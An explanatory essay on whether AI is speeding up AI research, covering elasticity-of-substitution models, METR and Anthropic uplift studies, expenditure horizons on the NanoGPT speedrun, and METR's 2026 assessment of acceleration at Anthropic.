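Labour and compute have grown at different rates, but the rates have been close enough for this to be a problem. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, staff grew 2.3-fold a year and compute 3.7-fold. The table shows the result of three years of growth at those rates, again with α = 2/3, alongside the results of equal growth and of a rise in labour alone.

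| σ | Research input if both inputs grow 100-fold | After three years at OpenAI's rates | If only labour grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 31 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 35 | 16 |

In the middle column, research input grows by a factor of 2.9 to 3.3 a year, depending on σ. If software efficiency triples every year, the estimated return to research, r, is about 1.03 for σ = 0.5 and about 0.93 for σ = 2. A small change in r therefore makes any of the three values of σ fit, and measurements of software progress are far too rough to distinguish between them. But the three values give very different forecasts once only labour grows.

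Over a longer period the inputs did diverge. Compute for AI experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the research workforce by three or four. Some people take this divergence, together with how AI companies spend their money, as evidence against a low σ. At σ = 0.5, a ten-thousandfold rise in compute per researcher should have cut spending on compute relative to wages by the same factor, because compute would have become so plentiful that more of it was nearly useless. But AI companies spend more on research compute than on researchers' salaries.

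This argument works only if raw compute is the right input. If the right input is near-frontier experiments, it has barely grown, and companies would have had to keep buying compute just to avoid falling behind. Interpreting the long record therefore depends on the same disputed definition. Randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, as Ho and Whitfill propose, would at least make compute vary independently of labour.

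### Better software makes experiments cheaper

Forethought points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If so, efficiency multiplies both inputs. Writing F for the CES function and K for the inference compute that runs AI workers, the Jones equation becomes

dA/dt = δ A^(1−β) × F(A E, A K)^λ = δ A^(1−β+λ) × F(E, K)^λ

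The second step uses the equal-growth result again, so A factors out of the function for any value of σ. With a fixed stock of chips, F(E, K) stays constant, and progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, which is the familiar condition r > 1. If so, even a σ near zero would not prevent an explosion.

That is a strong reply, but it assumes that training and inference efficiency improve together. Most experiments involve training, while AI workers depend on inference. If σ is below one and the compute needed per experiment falls more slowly than the compute needed to run AI workers, experiments will limit the rate of progress.

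Sceptics can also return to the argument that experiments must be run near frontier scale. Better algorithms make experiments and the largest training run more powerful by the same factor, so the ratio E/T doesn't change. Chan and colleagues accept that if experiments must keep up with frontier training runs, the limited data make a software intelligence explosion look impossible. They call the overall evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed because nobody knows whether experiments must keep up.

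A laboratory might avoid the problem by putting off training smarter models until it had an enormous AI workforce. In the meantime, it could keep training models of the same capability with less and less compute, which would make its AI workers cheaper.

Forethought adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress did not slow. This is decent evidence against a σ near zero. The evidence is weaker for individual companies, which may have kept up their large experiments by spending more.

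Whether research labour can replace experiment compute depends heavily on how small an experiment can be and still be informative. Researchers already use regularities in small training runs to predict the results of larger ones, and AI might get better at this, which would raise x and allow more useful experiments on the same chips. But Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) reports research from the University of Chicago's XLab suggesting that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the biggest historical gains depended on scale.

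Cheaper experiments also complicate the estimate of σ. The adjusted price in Whitfill and Wu's table accounts for software efficiency doubling every eight months, so the price of effective compute falls faster than the price of chips. This lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold of one, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. The adjustment seems incomplete, however, because it changes the price of compute but not the quantity. If better software makes each chip do more, effective compute per researcher has also risen faster.

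A rough correction is possible if both estimates reflect steady trends. The two estimates together imply that compute per researcher grew by about 1.4 log points a year and that wages rose relative to the price of compute by about 0.55. Adding 1.04 to each for software gives a σ of 2.45/1.59, or about 1.5. Labour and compute would then be substitutes again, though weaker ones than in the main estimate.

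### How low could the ceiling be?

Forethought also judges values of σ by the limit they imply on the pace of software progress. Economic estimates from other fields run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the pace to between 2 and 100 times today's, however many and however capable the AI researchers. Forethought finds a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, because a vast supply of excellent researchers could do so much to improve experiments and optimise code. It therefore favours a σ between 0.83 and 1.

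This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and it depends on the weights. With equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of about 32. With the same σ and two-thirds of the weight on compute, the ceiling is under 8, and a ceiling of 30 would require a σ of about 0.9.

Forethought expects the bottleneck to matter little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. But in the formula, again with equal weights, a thousandfold rise in labour raises research input to only about 10 times its starting level at σ = 0.83, compared with 32 times at σ = 1.

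There are better reasons to think that past estimates understate what AI labour could do. These estimates measure the effect of adding workers, but AI workers may also become smarter and faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median guess was six times. Substituting one input for another also tends to get easier over time, because people find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI workers might make such changes in weeks, whereas human organisations may take years.

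Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware.

### A static function in a dynamic process

Another objection, raised in 2026, is that a CES function has the wrong form for this question. It describes how inputs combine into output at a single moment, while an explosion depends on how discoveries accumulate. Extra labour might barely speed up this month's research on fixed chips, but the resulting discoveries could make the same chips more productive in every later month. The proposed alternative is a Jones-style equation in which accumulated ideas make both compute and researchers more effective.

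σ alone can't determine whether progress accelerates, but Whitfill and Wu put their CES function inside a Jones equation, so their model also has feedback over time. It doesn't include any effect of better software on experiments. The alternative model includes that effect, but it assumes that σ is one, because it uses the Cobb-Douglas form, which multiplies powers of compute and labour together. Its answer also depends on how much each advance improves AI researchers, which nobody has measured.

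Both approaches also have a problem with time. Ho and Whitfill note that, with enough researchers, the Jones equation allows almost instantaneous progress, even though experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to come in sequence. They describe a model by the economist Phil Trammell that combines research input and the existing level of software in a second CES function, which limits how much a sudden increase in researchers can achieve at once. This is more realistic, but the additional elasticity of substitution makes the model even harder to estimate.

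## How much AI adds to the output of researchers

The second factor in the loop condition, ε(R,C), is the percentage by which research input rises when AI capability rises by one per cent, with staff and all compute held fixed. If capability is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a value of 0.05 means that one more point on the index raises research input by about 5 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence for the value of ε(R,C). Two of them, writing for METR, call this the most uncertain relationship in their model.

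Most studies measure uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises people's speed or output, instead of the elasticity. Uplift compares today's tools with no AI, whereas the elasticity compares one model with a slightly better one. Many of the uplift figures are also for coding, which is only part of research.

### From faster coding to more research

If AI makes a fraction f of someone's work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

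1 / (1 − f + f/s)

By Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster a researcher can work overall. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of a researcher's week and AI makes it eight times as fast. The researcher then works 1/(0.6 + 0.05), or about 1.5, times as fast overall. Coding now takes only about 8 per cent of the week, so even instant coding would raise the factor only to 1.67.

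Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as its engineers merged more AI-written code. By August 2026, interactive AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

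People also change what they work on when some tasks become quicker. A survey published in May (METR, 2026) gives the example of an interactive dashboard that a researcher builds quickly with AI but that matters little to the project. Suppose AI cuts a researcher's core work from 40 hours a week to 30, and the researcher spends the other 10 on a dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as 16 hours of core work, the value of the week's output has risen by a factor of 56/40, or 1.4.

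AI sometimes does work that people would probably not have done themselves. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, and presumably nobody would have spent that long on it. In an August 2025 study listed under Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, which surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, staff also described using AI for tasks they had previously neglected.

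### Randomised trials

A randomised trial compares work done with and without AI, so nobody has to imagine working without it. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed the tasks they planned to do. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save them time, and Fortune reported that the result surprised both them and METR's researchers. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

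| Group | Effect of AI on task time | Confidence interval | Implied speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84× |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22× |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04× |

The first result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. In the follow-up, the problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

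All this removes from the data the people and tasks that gain most from AI, so the true effect is probably larger than the table suggests, though METR calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. The problem will get worse as the tools improve, at least for trials of this design. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials with fixed tasks.

### Asking people who use AI

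METR's May survey covered 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about value gave lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. This difference fits the idea that people use AI for a lot of work they would otherwise skip.

Even the value figures are probably too high. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. In METR's trial from about the same time, AI slowed developers down, and they overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. The two groups did different work, so this comparison is rough. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and was confident that both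 had overstated the gain.

METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have overreacted to it. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample isn't representative.

The highest figure from a laboratory comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, published in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and risks. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked about projects they would have worked on regardless, which should have excluded extra dashboards they would not have built without AI. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count them anyway, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a separate survey in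 the same system card, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

Even a correct figure for uplift would not establish how much faster AI progress becomes. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, rejects this and guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough. If the rate of progress is proportional to uplift raised to a constant power, that power is about 0.19 on Anthropic's estimate (taking the required uplift as fortyfold) and 0.43 on Redwood's. A fourfold uplift would then speed up progress by about 30 per cent on Anthropic's estimate and 80 per cent on Redwood's. Much of this disagreement is about how far experiments limit research,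 so better staff surveys would not resolve it.

### Code and research decisions at Anthropic

Company records avoid errors in self-assessment. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and by May Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality.

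Redwood Research has argued that even if AI writes 90 per cent of the code, engineers' productivity might less than double, because AI lets people generate very low-value code with little effort. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. Both views could be right if engineers and researchers benefit differently, but the calculation depends heavily on how much the additional code is worth.

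Wilmers and colleagues tracked the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted AI tools. Anthropic hiring more productive people therefore can't explain the rise, but employees may have adopted the tools when they had work that suited the tools.

Anthropic also tested research judgement, which is closer to what the growth model needs. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

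These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In a second set of 127, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, a model that won 64 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second would win about 42 per cent overall. Nobody knows the real split, so the improvement between models is more informative than the percentages.

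In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish a broader measure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates compute. It is the source of the figure that Claude leads 26 per cent of the work, which Campbell (2026) also reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. If that 26 per cent took no human time and the rest took as long as before, people could do about 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much. But Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and people still supervise the work it does, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

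### Comparing agents with people by cost

Another approach is to estimate how much it would cost to get the same improvement from people. In July, METR (2026) proposed such a measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent and people make equal progress on an optimisation problem. To find it, an analyst gives an agent a growing budget, records its progress, and compares this with what people achieve for the same money. In recent studies, agents have done better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

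METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight chips. Contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR (2026) had noted in April that the work resembles small-scale pretraining research, and that AI agents had received credit for four recent records. At least one method invented for the contest, the Muon optimiser, has since spread widely.

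METR first estimated how much it costs for people to make progress. Two leading contributors said that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and had cut training time by 9.8 per cent in total. METR combined this with estimates by an AI model that read the code for every record, and settled on 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent cut in training time, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This probably understates the cost, because one of the two contributors had also spent around 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, and the estimate excludes the published research that some improvements drew on.

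Surprisingly, the cost of a 1 per cent gain stayed about the same while training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones equation, this implies that β is close to zero over that range. METR doubts that β would stay close to zero over a wider range.

METR then ran six models on the problem, starting from a record set in March 2026 and spending up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that METR could confirm by re-testing. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, ended with speed-ups of about 1.5 and 1 per cent respectively. At the estimated rate, $10,000 spent on people would have produced a speed-up of about 4 per cent.

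Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted many of them. A better set-up would make the same gains cheaper but probably wouldn't make the final gains much larger. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas good enough to accept but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The acceptable ideas accounted for only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's.

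The horizon depends heavily on the estimate for people:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Stronger models have come out since July, so the dollar figures are probably out of date. The method also cannot give a horizon once agents find improvements as cheaply as people do at every budget, because the two curves then never cross.

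### The apple-picking model

Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, a laboratory that runs it twice may not get twice the gain. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty explain why with their "apple-picking" model. An agent can find only certain types of improvement, such as better settings, while people can find other types as well. The agent is like a picker without a ladder, who quickly clears the lower branches and then can't reach any more apples, so a second picker of the same height doesn't help much.

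A simplified example, with invented numbers close to the results for Opus 4.8, shows how the curves behave. Suppose an agent can find improvements totalling at most 1.5 per cent, and has found 1.5 × (1 − e^(−x/1000)) per cent after spending x dollars. Suppose also that people find improvements of 1 per cent for every $2,500 spent.

| Spending | Gain by the agent | Gain by people |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.59% | 0.20% |
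| $1,000 | 0.95% | 0.40% |
| $3,650 | 1.46% | 1.46% |
| $10,000 | 1.50% | 4.00% |

The expenditure horizon here is $3,650, but a sensible laboratory would stop spending on the agent at about $1,320, because after that the next dollar achieves more if it goes to people. By then the agent has gained 1.1 per cent, which would have cost $2,750 in human labour, so it has saved about $1,430. METR calls this the cost saving and considers it somewhat closer to an agent's economic value than the horizon is, though harder to estimate.

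The model predicts that agents should do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, as they did on NanoGPT. It also predicts that agents' performance relative to people should not depend on how much people have already worked on the problem, which would follow if people use up the easy and hard improvements in equal proportion. Agents' relative performance should be lower if other agents have already worked on the problem, because those agents would have taken the improvements that agents could reach. METR's starting point already included at least one AI-generated improvement, which may have lowered the results.

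A result from Anthropic looks very different but fits the first prediction. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. At METR's wage, those hours cost only $600 to $1,200, and the best agents also beat people on NanoGPT at that budget.

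Other evidence fits less well. On NanoGPT, the newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars, so they slowed but did not stop. On an open problem in AI safety, agents given about $18,000 of compute closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour week for both researchers would cost $12,000, so the agents were still far ahead at a similar budget. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The point at which agents run out of ideas probably varies a lot between problems.

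The time horizon also measures only agents working alone. A researcher who gives agents the easier parts of a project and does the rest may do better than either would alone, and most research at AI companies is now closer to this arrangement.

### Turning uplift into an elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough attempt to derive ε(R,C) from uplift. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear uplift. If uplift has since gone from nothing to fourfold, each point has added 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 per cent. They think this is probably too high because they doubt the fourfold figure. A twofold uplift would give about 4 per cent.

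Other weaknesses in the calculation also tend to make the result too high. The fourfold figure describes people's output, but research also needs experiments. If labour has a third of the weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, quadrupling it multiplies research input by only 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which comes to about 3 per cent a point. Researchers also ran far more agents in 2026 than in early 2025, so part of the uplift came from more inference compute, which the elasticity is supposed to hold fixed. In addition, the staff were rating Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. On the other hand, 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the latest points may have added more than the earlier ones.

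An indirect route avoids uplift altogether. Suppose that AI labour, N, depends on inference compute, K, and capability according to

N = K × C^γ

Here γ measures how much better models are worth compared with more copies. A one per cent rise in capability adds γ per cent to AI labour. If laboratories minimise costs, a one per cent rise in AI labour adds S(K) per cent to research input, where S(K) is the share of research spending that goes on inference. Therefore

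ε(R,C) = γ × S(K)

Cunningham and colleagues put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, using a 2023 study of how far developers can trade training compute against inference compute. The table shows how much one more ECI point adds to research input at several possible spending shares.

| Inference share of research spending | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| 16% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

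The 16 per cent is the rough estimate for OpenAI at list prices. Anthropic has started to publish figures that could help determine an actual share, although they cover compute and not salaries. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking a related measure, the share of research spending that goes to capital.

The estimate of γ is no more reliable. It comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. It also implies that the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is equivalent to running 11 to 120 times as many copies of the older model. That might be reasonable for tasks that both models can do. But if the apple-picking model is right, the newer model can find some improvements that no number of copies of the older one could, and a constant γ would understate what better models add.

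A higher ECI score may also bring little improvement in some parts of research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the organisation's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

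## Detecting faster progress at a laboratory and attributing it to AI

Studies of uplift measure the extra output of individual researchers, and analysts then have to guess how much that output adds to AI progress. Analysts can also track the capability of a laboratory's models and check whether it has begun to rise faster. This captures the combined effect of everything the laboratory does, but it can't separate AI's contribution from anything else that changed at the same time.

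### Estimating a change of slope

A common method fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

y = a + b t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here y is a capability score, t is time and t₀ is the date of the break. The score rises by b points per year before the break and by b + c points per year after it. The slope ratio, (b + c)/b, is the factor by which progress has sped up.

Suppose an index that used to rise 12 points a year gains 23 points in the latest year. The slope ratio is 23/12, or 1.9. But a single jump of 11 points, with progress otherwise at the old rate, would produce the same gain, and we can tell the two cases apart only by looking at the scores of models released during the year. The ratio also depends on the old slope as much as on the new one. If the 12 points came from an unusually slow period and the normal rate was 16, the ratio is only 1.4.

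Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four capability measures. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of the measures, two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

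More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis on daily values interpolated between releases.

A clear break in a capability series can show when progress changed, but not why. The break Epoch AI found coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but in the same few months developers also started using much more inference compute and more reinforcement learning. To explain the change, an analyst needs other evidence about what the laboratory was doing, and outsiders rarely have any.

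### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got some of that evidence in 2026, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The fullest summary is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list, which also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

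METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, but it had their benchmark scores and the dates on which most employees got access to them. These data matter for estimating a slope because a company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

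The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth rate relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
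| METR's main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

If the main estimate is right, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks and draws partly on evidence that METR could not publish. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it.

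### How solid is the doubling?

The 95 per cent interval lies well above one, but Brinsa reports that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so this wider range is a better guide to what the index alone can establish.

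The baseline is also a weak point because Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is. The figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. METR suggests this may be because the index underrates Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The break could also have been a one-time jump rather than a change in the rate of progress. In Anthropic's spring fit, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it roughly five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a later and weaker model, was only about one point above it. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate. Including the recent internal models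 makes that reading much less plausible and raises the estimated ratio to 1.9, from Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7.

The measurements may get worse. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already get most of the questions right. Another METR report from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

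Some evidence from outside the index supports a figure near two. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

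Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has probably sped up, but the size of the speedup is much less certain than the headline suggests.

### Looking for the cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute growth is the most obvious rival explanation because a company can get better scores by training larger models.

Hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. But in the earlier spending example, raising staff growth from twofold to threefold a year barely changed the growth of research input. Hiring on that scale could not double the pace of progress unless the new people were exceptionally good. Better training data is another possible explanation.

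METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, reports a consistent account from Anthropic, which interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. By October 2026, METR thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though it called this a guess with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

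AI mainly assisted people. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs of such contributions.

In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

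Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the most specific objection to the 80 per cent figure. Ruling out training compute leaves open the compute that researchers use for experiments, and if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

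If AI multiplies labour by K and the company also multiplies research compute by K, progress speeds up by a factor of K. On a logarithmic scale, 55 per cent of that speed-up comes from labour and 45 per cent from compute. AI's share of the total acceleration then falls from 80 to 44 per cent, and compute accounts for 36 per cent.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. If chips were scarce and research compute rose only by a factor of the square root of K, labour's part would be 0.55/(0.55 + 0.225), or 71 per cent, and AI's share of the total about 57 per cent. So the size of the correction depends on figures that only Anthropic has.

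How much progress is "due to AI" also depends on whether AI gets credit for added research compute. If Anthropic moved chips to research because AI had made researchers faster, neither change would have happened without AI, and it is fair to credit AI with both. But a forecast of progress on a fixed stock of chips should leave out the part that needed more compute. Tadepalli's smaller share is more relevant for the growth model, because ε(R,C), the elasticity of research input with respect to capability in the loop condition, also holds compute fixed.

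### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

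The missing items are among the most important for fitting a growth model, because estimates of algorithmic progress would help to measure A directly, whereas the published index measures capability, C. Readers can partly judge the doubling for themselves, but they have to take the 80 per cent largely on trust.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the private evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

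### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted material.

Capability depends on both training compute and software, so if compute grows no faster than before, any acceleration in capability must come from software. If software and compute used to contribute equally, software progress must become three times as fast for capability progress to become twice as fast. If software contributed twice as much as compute, software progress must become 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

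Labour is only one input to software progress. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function and compute is fixed, a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. With the one-third weight on labour that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, it requires the cube, or 8 to 27 times as much. If Tadepalli is right that research compute rose too, the required increase in labour is smaller.

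The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore puts today's uplift at perhaps 10, close to the 12 in the Slack polls. This agreement gives the estimate little support, because the polls are weak evidence and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

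In the growth equation, this last requirement can be very demanding. Suppose the return to research, r, is one, and software efficiency used to triple each year (1.1 log points) but now grows 2.5 times as fast. Research input then has to grow by an extra 1.65 log points a year to hold the new pace. If all of that extra growth comes from labour, which has a weight of one-half in research input, uplift has to grow by 3.3 log points, or about 27-fold, every year. If r is two, uplift still has to grow about fivefold a year. If the faster pace lasts without a matching rise in compute, AI's contribution must be growing very quickly.

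Cotra expects researchers to speed up more and more as AI improves, and argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR estimated a single change in the growth rate, which does not show compounding, because compounding requires the rate to keep changing.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also build on METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They put the AI-driven part of the acceleration at 1.7 times and sharply shorten their forecasts. Their figure is close to 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. It therefore depends on both an uncertain index and a guess about what caused the acceleration.

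### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

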